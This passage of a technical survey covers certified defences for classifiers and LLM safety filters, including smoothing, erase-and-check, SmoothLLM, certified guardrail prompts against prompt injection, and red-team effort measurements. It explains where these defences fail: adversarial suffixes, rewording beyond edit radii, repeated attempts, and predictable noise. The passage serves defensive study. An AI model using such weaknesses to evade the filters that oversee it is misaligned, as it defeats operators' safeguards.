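Even a small radius covers a huge number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an attacker can change one token of a 20-token prompt in about a million ways, and two tokens in about 480 billion.

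### Smoothing by random deletion

Randomized smoothing works for text if the system deletes random tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. Suppose it deletes each token with probability p, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many such copies. An attacker then substitutes r tokens. With probability pʳ, the system deletes all r of them, and the remaining text is exactly what it would have been without the attack. If class A originally had a vote share of p_A, its share after the attack is therefore at least

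$$p_A-(1-p^r).$$

With p = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, six substitutions can lower the share to 52.1% at worst, and seven can lower it to 46.8%, so the certified radius with two classes is six. Random deletion can also remove a token the attacker inserted, or one the attacker would have removed, so similar arguments show that the classifier in this example is safe against any six substitutions, insertions, or deletions.

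The price is that the classifier sees only a tenth of the text. A 200-token review still has about 20 tokens left, but a 20-token message has only two. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the deletion rate for longer texts. For a text of n tokens, their basic rule is

$$p(n)=\max\left(p_{\min},\ 1-\frac{k}{n}\right),$$

which leaves about k tokens in any sufficiently long text. With k = 20 and a minimum rate of 0.9, the system deletes 98% of a 1,000-token article. If p_A is still 0.99, the radius for substitutions rises from six to 33.

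As with Gaussian noise, changing the noise from one input to another can invalidate a certificate. Here the deletion rate depends only on the input's length, which r edits can change by at most r. The certification procedure checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions (28 for six edits) and calculates the worst vote at the new length's deletion rate. The radius is valid only if the original class wins in every case.

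Huang and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, a language model commonly used for classification, on spam detection, unreliable news detection, and two sentiment tasks. Compared with earlier methods, it raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts, and the results were mixed on short restaurant and business reviews.

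They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text, that corresponds to only about five more permitted edits, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

### Erase-and-check

A suffix is easier to defend against, because the original request remains intact at the start of the prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) use this in a method called erase-and-check. The system runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each, until it has erased d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

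If an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request. The system is therefore certain to block the attack if the filter flags that request on its own. If the filter catches 95% of plain harmful requests, the system catches at least 95% of them with any suffix of up to d tokens. This guarantee requires no noise, voting or assumption about how the attacker chose the suffix.

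The guarantee requires only 21 checks for a 20-token suffix, but many more if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. To cover up to five inserted tokens in a 30-token prompt, the system would have to check 174,437 versions. More checks also make it more likely that the system blocks a harmless prompt. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate, 21 independent checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would usually be lower because the versions overlap heavily.

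A suffix can also make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check would still block the prompt, because it doesn't account for added words that change the meaning.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies the voting idea to a chatbot's answers. The system makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then judges whether each answer complies with a harmful request and follows the majority. If each copy independently gives a safe answer with probability α, the probability that the defence succeeds is

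$$\sum_{j\,\ge\,N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

With 11 copies and α = 0.8, at least six copies are safe with probability 98.8%. But voting helps only if α is above one half. With α = 0.4, the defence succeeds 24.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

The certificate therefore depends on how α is calculated. *SmoothLLM* assumes that an attack string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed, so the developer has to know k for an attack that may not exist yet. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, half of them in the attack string, and the system changes 20 characters at random in each copy. If k is 8, about 88% of copies contain enough changes to disable the attack, and with 11 copies the defense succeeds with a probability of 99.9%. If k is 12, only about 24% of copies do, and the guaranteed probability falls to about 3%.

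*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to test the assumption that attacks never succeed after enough character changes. It found strong evidence against such a strict cutoff. The paper proposes assuming instead that an attack still works with some probability ε after k changes. In the example with k = 8, ε = 0.1 lowers the defense's guaranteed success probability from 99.9% to 98.6%, and ε = 0.3 lowers it to 79%.

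The revised assumption is more realistic, but ε still has to come from tests of particular attacks. An attacker can look for a prompt that still works after more character changes, and a request written in ordinary sentences may remain readable despite many misspellings. The SmoothLLM formula is correct, but it applies only to attacks that satisfy its assumption.

### Radii certified for recent models

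Three recent papers report certified radii for larger language models. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that flag harmful requests. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies classification and mathematical problems. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a safety filter that reads text and images together. The table gives their average radii.

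| Model and task | Changes covered | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, detecting harmful requests | Token substitutions anywhere | 2.02 tokens |
| GPT-4o, detecting harmful requests | Character substitutions anywhere | 3.84 characters |
| Llama 3 8B, detecting harmful requests | Token substitutions after a fixed beginning | 6.41 tokens |
| ChatGPT-3.5, sentiment of film reviews | Word substitutions in a shortened text | 1.58 words |
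| ChatGPT-3.5, topics of news articles | Word substitutions in a shortened text | 3.51 words |
| ChatGPT-3.5, mathematical word problems | Word substitutions in a shortened text | 1.16 words |
| LLaVA-Guard, harmful combinations of text and image | Added suffix tokens | 3.07 tokens |
| LLaVA-Guard, same task | One suffix token and an image perturbation | ℓ2 radius 3.76 |
| LLaVA-Guard, same task | Token edits anywhere | 0.33 tokens |

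### Detectors with a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues smooth a detector by randomly replacing or masking tokens, then use the same Neyman-Pearson argument as for Gaussian noise to find the worst possible vote after an attack. Their result for SmoothLLM's character changes needs no assumption about k, but it gives the GPT-4o detector an average certified radius of less than four characters.

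Their detector blocks a prompt if more than 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful, so it does not require a majority. The bound for random deletion also applies to masking. When the system masks each token with probability 0.1, the guaranteed share of flagged copies is at most 10% after one substitution, 1% after two, and 100 in a million after four, which is still above the threshold. After five, it is at most 10 in a million, so four is the largest possible radius at this setting.

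This also shows why the threshold matters. If the detector needed 10% or 50% of copies to look harmful, even one substitution could defeat the certificate. In the configurations Chen and colleagues examined, raising the threshold to either level reduced the average radius to zero for both token methods.

Using such a low threshold would take a lot of computation. A prompt exactly at the threshold produces one flagged copy in about 22,000, so a service would need tens of thousands of runs to recognise it reliably. The certificates used a million samples per prompt. The underlying detector must also flag almost no noisy copies of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using a collection of harmless prompts, but note that this does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate in deployment.

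A radius of two tokens may be close to the largest desirable for these prompts. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens in each request must lose their meaning before it stops being harmful. By this estimate, a detector that always agreed with human judgement would have an average radius of at most 2.12 tokens. A detector with a larger average radius would have to flag some harmless requests.

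For longer prompts, smoothing becomes the main limit. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the human estimate rose to 14.60 tokens, but the Llama 3 detector's certified radius reached only 6.62 with random replacement at a rate of 25%.

In the suffix test, the system left the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, added padding at the end, and smoothed everything after those ten tokens. The larger radius in this test, 6.41, counts substitutions in the padded text. The certificate does not cover insertions, so it does not guarantee robustness to every six-token suffix an attacker might add. With a replacement rate of 100%, the radius becomes infinite only because the detector ignores everything after the tenth token.

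### Conditions behind the CluCERT figures

CluCERT asks a language model to keep only the most important words of a text. It then hides some of those words, replaces them with synonyms, and groups the resulting copies by meaning. It takes a vote within the largest group. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 copies per text and obtained larger average radii than two earlier methods on all three tasks.

The first limitation is that the radius applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits the original, and changing one word there could alter which words the language model keeps. A radius of 1.58 words therefore does not guarantee that changing any one word of a film review will leave the answer unchanged.

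The calculation also depends on a factor γ, which limits how much a changed word can affect the vote. Suppose the system leaves four words out of ten visible in each copy, so a substituted word appears in 40% of copies. If class A has 88% of the vote, the worst case with γ = 1 is 88% − 40% = 48%, and certification fails. Wang and colleagues set γ approximately equal to the vote share, assuming that the vote is independent of which words are visible. The worst case is then 88% − 0.88 × 40% = 52.8%, and certification succeeds.

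Two other steps weaken the proof. It assumes that hiding a changed word makes the original and altered texts identical, but the synonym that replaces a hidden word depends on that word, so "good" and "awful" would lead to different replacements. The vote also excludes copies outside the largest group, and Khilji and colleagues showed for Gaussian smoothing that discarding copies can make an ordinary radius too large. The CluCERT figures are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as proven radii.

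### Text and images together

A filter that reads both text and images needs a joint certificate, which covers changes to both at once. Suppose 90% of noisy copies are flagged and the threshold is 50%. Changing the image alone might lower the share to 60%, and so might changing the text alone, but both changes together could take it below 50%. Delattre and colleagues therefore rank the noisy copies by how much the combined attack changes their probability, and use that ranking to calculate the lowest share that could be flagged.

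The evaluation of LLaVA-Guard used 400 examples in which the text and the image are each harmless but their combination is not. The averages in the table come from a subset of 100 for which at least one of the compared methods gave a useful certificate. Image-only smoothing gave an average radius of 3.99, and also protecting against one added token reduced it only to 3.76.

The share of examples with a certificate fell quickly as attacks grew larger. With noise of σ = 0.5, the filter had 38% certified accuracy against three suffix tokens combined with an image perturbation of size 0.5. Against five or more suffix tokens, it certified almost nothing, even when the image barely changed. Certifying an example took about 500 seconds on an H100 data-centre graphics card.

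Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold of 46 in a million, which also makes the image radii look large compared with those of ordinary classifiers. For an image alone, the Gaussian theorem gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) + 3.91) at this threshold. A vote share of 50% gives a radius of 3.91σ, whereas a classifier that needs a majority would get zero.

### Filters and free text

A filter is much easier to certify than a chatbot's answers. A filter gives one of two outputs, so a system can run it on noisy copies of the input and count the votes. A chatbot may give a different answer to every copy, even when all the answers are acceptable. A developer can add a judge that labels each answer safe or unsafe, as SmoothLLM does, but the certificate then covers the judge's labels and not the wording of the answer.

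The required vote share is another obstacle. If the system masks each token with probability 0.25, the bound guarantees the original decision at most a 25% share of the votes after one substitution. That is more than enough for a detector that blocks a prompt when 46 copies in a million look harmful, but for a chatbot that answers a single noisy copy, it means only that at least a quarter of answers are safe.

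Chen and colleagues also consider certifying that an answer does not begin with "sure", because many attacks aim to produce that word. This reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question, but the guarantee does not cover attacks that aim for a different opening. Certifying the whole answer is still difficult in practice, so their experiments cover only detectors.

### Why rewording escapes an edit radius

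The sentences "Cancel my meeting with Anna tomorrow" and "Please take tomorrow's appointment with Anna off my calendar" ask for the same thing, but turning one into the other takes seven word edits, well beyond most of the radii above.

Certifying a larger radius would not solve the problem. A radius of seven words around the first sentence would include every sentence of up to seven words, so the classifier would have to give all of them the same answer. Edit distance puts many unrelated short sentences closer together than two sentences with the same meaning. Huang and colleagues therefore call it a "syntactic surrogate" for whether an attack preserves meaning.

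### Safeguard evaluations measured in effort

Developers who cannot certify a whole system often report how much work an attack takes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of filters that Anthropic built to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In the test, 183 participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours looking for a single approach that would make the chatbot answer ten forbidden questions in detail. None of them found an approach that worked on all ten.

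If successful attacks arrived at a constant average rate, 3,000 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. But the participants spent only about 16 hours each on average, so the test provides little evidence about a team that works together for months and builds on what it learns. The prototype also refused harmless requests too often for normal use, so the result does not automatically apply to a less strict version.

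The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. Each time is only an upper limit on the effort required, because other experts might know a faster method. The comparison is still good evidence that the later safeguards were harder for similar experts to defeat.

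The effort may also be needed only once. If an attack takes seven hours to find and then works for 1,000 requests, the search averages about 25 seconds per request. An evaluation should therefore report both how long an attack took to find and how often it works once found. Results measured in queries have the same limitation, and they also depend on how much information each answer reveals.

These measurements can justify a claim such as "attackers like these are unlikely to succeed within this budget" if the test sample is large enough and the deployed system is the same one that was tested. Unlike the query bounds of Głuch and Urbanke, they do not cover every search strategy.

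### Certified guardrail prompts

A developer can use test results to prove a narrower claim about a filter's average error rate. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for guardrails in which a general language model decides whether to allow or block an input. The developer controls the guardrail through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, and aims to find one that lets through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

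Their simpler procedure writes 20 candidate prompts using one dataset and tests them on another. It calculates an upper confidence bound on each prompt's rate of missed attacks, corrected for testing 20 candidates. For example, with 200 attacks in the test set, a 10% limit on the miss rate and an overall error probability of 10%, a prompt passes if it misses at most nine attacks (4.5%). The gap between 4.5% and 10% allows for chance. Among the prompts that pass, the procedure selects the one that allows the most harmless inputs.

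Sometimes no candidate prompt passes, so a second procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to their errors. Repeatedly adjusting prompts to the same test set would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound, so CRISP reveals only limited information about the certification data and accounts for each check. It was tested in 12 settings against prompt injection, in which inputs contain instructions meant to divert a model from its task. CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12, while the simpler procedure failed in four. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on a separate test set.

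Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker try up to 100 versions of each attack, and counted the attack as missed if the guardrail allowed any version. The test used GPT-4o mini as the judge and a dataset of instructions hidden in other text. The missed-attack rate of the CRISP prompt with a 10% limit stayed at or below 7% through 100 attempts. MIPROv2 and GEPA, two optimisers with no such limit, produced prompts whose rates reached 80% by 40 and 100 attempts, respectively.

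The comparison favours the certified prompt partly because it is stricter. In ordinary tests, it allowed only 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 88% for MIPROv2 and 90% for GEPA. A certified prompt with a 30% limit allowed 86% of harmless inputs but missed 20% of attacks on the first attempt. The strict prompt's result under repeated attempts therefore does not show that a more practical prompt would do as well.

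The certificate covers one attempt per attack, on inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the test data. Jawad and colleagues state that it excludes repeated attempts and adaptive attackers. The strict prompt missed 2% of single attempts. If each of 100 attempts independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. The observed rate was much lower because the guardrail blocked most attacks in every version tried, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

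A developer could certify a limit for repeated attempts by treating each set of 100 attempts as one test case. The same confidence bound would then apply to the share of attacks that succeed within 100 attempts. The bound would cover only the procedure that generated those attempts, and an attacker could use a better one.

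## Choosing between the guarantees and combining them

The choice between a certificate and a query limit depends mostly on the answers to the five questions below. Their order matters because an early answer can rule out a whole approach.

### Who holds the weights?

A query limit on the service does not stop an attacker who has the weights or can rebuild the model, so the operator should also ask who has the training data, whether the model is a lightly altered public one, and whether suppliers or former staff kept copies. If any answer is doubtful, the operator needs a certificate.

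### Can the operator describe the harmful changes?

A certificate needs a set of input changes defined precisely enough for a program to use, such as an ℓ2 ball, up to 20 added tokens, or a sticker of a given size. If most realistic attacks fall outside every such set, as rewording does, the operator has to rely mainly on limiting and monitoring queries. A certificate that covers only some attacks can still be useful, because it leaves fewer for the other defences to stop.

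### Can the operator count queries and tie them to a person?

A query limit works only if the operator can count everything one attacker sends. Comparing queries across all users helps when an attacker uses several accounts, but Rashid and Such's detector keeps a fixed-length history and drops the oldest queries as new ones arrive. If the history holds a million queries and the service receives 100,000 a day, an attacker can wait ten days between related queries, and each will be gone from the history before the next arrives.

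Without payment or identity checks, a limit per account slows an attacker down but doesn't support a guarantee.

### How much computation can each input bear?

| Network runs per answer | Suitable methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | A Lipschitz network, or an ordinary model with query monitoring |
| About 2 | Interval bounds, for a network trained to keep them tight |
| About 20 | Erase-and-check, for short suffixes |
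| 100 to 1,000 | Smoothed answers, with certificates computed in advance for chosen inputs |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | A new smoothing certificate for every input |

Many services don't need a new certificate for every input. A service that blocks a fixed list of images can certify each image once, in advance. Each certificate also covers altered versions of that image within its radius, so the live system only has to compute the smoothed answer.

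### Is one failure tolerable?

If a mistake does little harm and staff can correct it, a guarantee about the average error rate may be enough. If a single successful attack, such as a fraudulent payment, does lasting damage, the operator needs a bound on the chance that any of the attacker's attempts succeeds. A certificate can provide this bound when the operator also limits queries.

### Turning a certificate into a query bound

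The following bound is a derivation from two propositions that Cohen and colleagues proved, and they do not state it themselves. Suppose CERTIFY has returned class A and radius R for an input x, with error probability α₀. The live system answers with PREDICT, the short voting procedure, which returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's with probability at most α per call. An attacker sends q inputs, all within R of x, and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Then

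$$\Pr[\text{some call returns a class other than } A] \ \le\ \alpha_0 + q\alpha.$$

If the certificate is valid, the smoothed classifier returns A at every input the attacker can send. PREDICT draws new noise after each input arrives, so the attacker can't learn anything about that noise from earlier answers. Each call therefore has at most an α chance of error, however the attacker chose the input, and the chance of at least one error in q calls is at most qα.

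The table shows qα, without the certificate's own error probability.

| α per call | 1,000 calls | 1,000,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100% | No guarantee |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

At the usual α of 0.001, the bound on the chance of error reaches 100% after 1,000 calls, so it guarantees nothing. The slightly sharper bound, 1 − (1 − α)^q, is still 63% at that point. With α = 10⁻⁹, the chance of error is at most 0.1% after a million calls.

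This query bound holds even if the attacker has the weights, because it depends on hidden noise that is drawn only after the attacker sends the input. It is also far stronger than the bound for Głuch and Urbanke's universal defence, which guarantees less than one query for an image perturbation of size 0.5. But it covers only inputs inside the certified radius, and it does not prevent abstentions or correct a wrong class.

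### Why a much smaller α needs few extra samples

PREDICT answers when fair coin tosses would be unlikely to produce such an uneven vote. If 60% of n votes go to one of two classes, a standard inequality limits that chance to

$$2e^{-2n(0.6-0.5)^2} = 2e^{-0.02n}.$$

The chance shrinks by a constant factor with each vote, so the number of votes needed grows only with log(1/α). Each tenfold reduction in α takes about 115 more votes here. About 380 votes are enough for α = 10⁻³, 1,070 for 10⁻⁹ and 1,420 for 10⁻¹².

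The same holds for certificates. The largest radius CERTIFY can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which does not change if the operator reduces α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ and triples n.

An operator can also get a stronger bound by accepting a slightly smaller radius. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a certified radius of 1.15, class A keeps at least 60% of the true vote at every point within 1.02 of the input. PREDICT can return another class there only if A gets less than half of the sampled votes. With 1,000 samples, the chance of this is about one in ten billion per call, or 0.01% over a million calls, even with α at 0.001.

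### Fresh noise and reused noise

The argument fails if the system uses the same noise for every call. The first answer then reveals something about the noise used for the second, so the chance of error on the second call may exceed α. An attacker who learns the noise would also have many misclassified images to find. If one image in a billion within the certified ball gave the wrong vote with that noise, a ball of 10²⁰ images would contain 100 billion such images.

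Fresh noise has a disadvantage too, because it lets an attacker repeat one input until the system makes a mistake (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence against copying a classifier through its answers, avoids fresh randomness so that repeated queries reveal nothing new. However, this makes the system's errors permanent, so an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

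One compromise is to compute the noise from the input and a secret key, using a cryptographic function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Repeating an input then gives the same answer, while a different input gets noise that looks new. The qα bound would apply to the number of different inputs, as long as the key stays secret and the attacker cannot break the function. Security also depends on the random number generator, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines attacks on smoothing that exploit it.

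### A network-intrusion detector

An intrusion detector classifies network connections as normal or as types of attack, using features such as port numbers, packet sizes and timings. An attacker can set some of these directly, but others depend on the computer at the other end of the connection. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) therefore adds noise only to the features that an attacker directly controls. The ordinary smoothing theorem then applies to changes in those features, provided the rest stay fixed.

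The study fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, to read the features as text. It certified 160 connections from CIC-IDS-2018, 120 from HIKARI-2021 and 168 from RT-IoT2022, all public datasets, with σ = 0.25 and 200 votes per connection.

Training on noisy data was essential. On the first two datasets, certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.05 was 14% to 57% without it and 68% to 100% with it. On RT-IoT2022, the two models reached only 4% and 10% with the same training. Doubling the number of noisy copies in training raised these to 76% and 69%, but lowered Llama 3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%. An operator would need to tune the training on their own traffic.

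The benefit of limiting the noise to controllable features is less clear. On CIC-IDS-2018, Llama 3 reached 76% with limited noise and 57% when trained and certified with noise on every feature. On HIKARI-2021, noise on every feature did better, at 99% compared with 82%, and its certificate also covers more changes.

Li also attacked the smoothed models with perturbations prepared on a different classifier. The table compares the results, in per cent.

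| Dataset and model | Size of change | Certified accuracy (ℓ2) | Measured robustness (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 0.05 | 67.5 | 91.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 0.15 | 59.4 | 91.4 |
| HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 | 0.05 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 | 0.15 | 70.0 | 100.0 |

The two columns have different denominators, as Li warns. Certified accuracy is a share of all connections, so wrong answers and abstentions count as failures. Measured robustness is a share of only the connections that the model classified correctly before the attack. The smoothed Qwen3 model classified 79% of CIC-IDS-2018 connections correctly, so 91.4% of those is roughly 72% of all connections, which reduces the gap in the first row from 24 percentage points to about 5.

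The attack and the certificate also use different norms. An ℓ∞ change of 0.05 to each of the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018 can have an ℓ2 size of 0.187, and Qwen3's certified accuracy at that radius was 55.0%. For Llama 3 on HIKARI-2021, certified accuracy was 65.0% at the corresponding radius of 0.25. A stronger attack might also lower the measured figures, since this one was not designed for the smoothed language models.

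The certificates do not cover some simple attacks. A TCP flag, a yes-or-no marker in a packet, is 0 or 1 in this study, so changing one flag is a perturbation of size 1. With 200 votes and σ = 0.25, no certified radius can exceed 0.456, which is too small to cover that change. An attacker who delays packets may also change timing averages that the study treats as only indirectly controllable, and the certificate holds only if those averages stay fixed.

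Each class has at most 40 sampled connections, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 percentage points per class. Li also trained each model with only one random seed. Li concludes that 200 runs per connection are too many for real-time use, so a smaller classifier may be more practical. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 53%, 67% and 74% on the three datasets at radius 0.05 without training on noise.

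For now, an operator could use certificates offline to compare detectors on known attacks, and monitor repeated connection attempts in the live network. A query limit alone would be a weak guarantee, because an attacker may be able to buy the same detector and test attacks on it privately.

### A vision model on a device the attacker owns

Suppose a carmaker sells cars whose cameras read road signs. An attacker can buy a car, extract the model and test alterations for months before altering a real sign. The carmaker cannot count those tests, so it needs a certificate.

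The attacker would probably use a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, so an ℓ2 ball is the wrong set of changes to certify against. Li mentions derandomized smoothing, a 2020 method for this threat that takes a vote over parts of the image. A simplified version divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and a network classifies each square separately. A 40 by 40 pixel sticker with its sides parallel to the grid can touch at most nine squares. If 34 squares vote for "stop" and 15 for another sign, the sticker can at worst change the vote to 25 against 24, so the answer is certain to stay "stop". The weakness is that the network must recognise the sign from small pieces.

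An attacker may instead want to fool a model on their own device, such as a phone that blocks certain pictures. If they can alter the software, they can bypass the model or replace its answer, and a certificate gives no protection. The manufacturer would first have to secure the hardware.

### A paid content filter behind an interface

Here the operator keeps the weights, sees every query and can require payment details. This makes query limits practical, as well as stateful detection, which looks for sequences of queries that resemble an attacker's search. Certificates are harder to use because they do not cover rewording.

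Suppose the operator wants at most a 1% chance that an attacker with 10,000 queries gets a banned message through. If the attempts are independent, each can have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million test attempts of the same kind, all of which would have to fail. A query limit reduces the risk, but testing is unlikely to prove that the risk is this small.

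The operator can add certificates for narrower threats, such as erase-and-check for short suffixes. For a list of 10,000 banned images, the operator could compute each certificate with α₀ = 10⁻⁷ and answer each query with α = 10⁻⁹. Over a million queries, the chance of any wrong answer inside the certified radii would then be at most 0.2%, with 0.1% from the certificates and 0.1% from the queries. Cropping or redrawing an image would usually take it outside those radii, so the operator would still need to monitor queries.

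Smoothing may also help protect an image filter even when it provides no certificate. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) reports that smoothing defeats leading black-box attacks with much smaller parameters than certification papers suggest. This result covers only the attacks tested, so the operator should also test attacks that adapt to the noise.

### A model with published weights

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and remove any noise or filter that the developer added, so neither guarantee can stop them from misusing their own copy.

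The developer may still need to protect a service that runs the same model. A query limit offers little protection, because an attacker can prepare the adversarial input on the public copy. The qα bound and any certificate for the service remain valid. The service must draw its noise privately, because an attacker could predict the noise from a random seed published with the weights.

Publishing the weights also lets honest users compute certificates on their own inputs instead of trusting the developer's figures. They need the repaired sampling method described earlier, because a dishonest developer could design a model to exploit rounding errors.

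### Standards and practical use

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. Such standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A customer who cites this one in a contract should still specify the permitted changes, the required radius, and whether a certificate may have a small chance of error, as smoothing certificates do.

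NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks helps with an earlier step, because an operator has to describe the attacker before choosing either guarantee.

There is little public evidence of certificates protecting live services. The certification results described so far come from test datasets, often with only a few hundred inputs, and don't show how a certified system performs against real attackers. But companies may use certificates without publishing the results.
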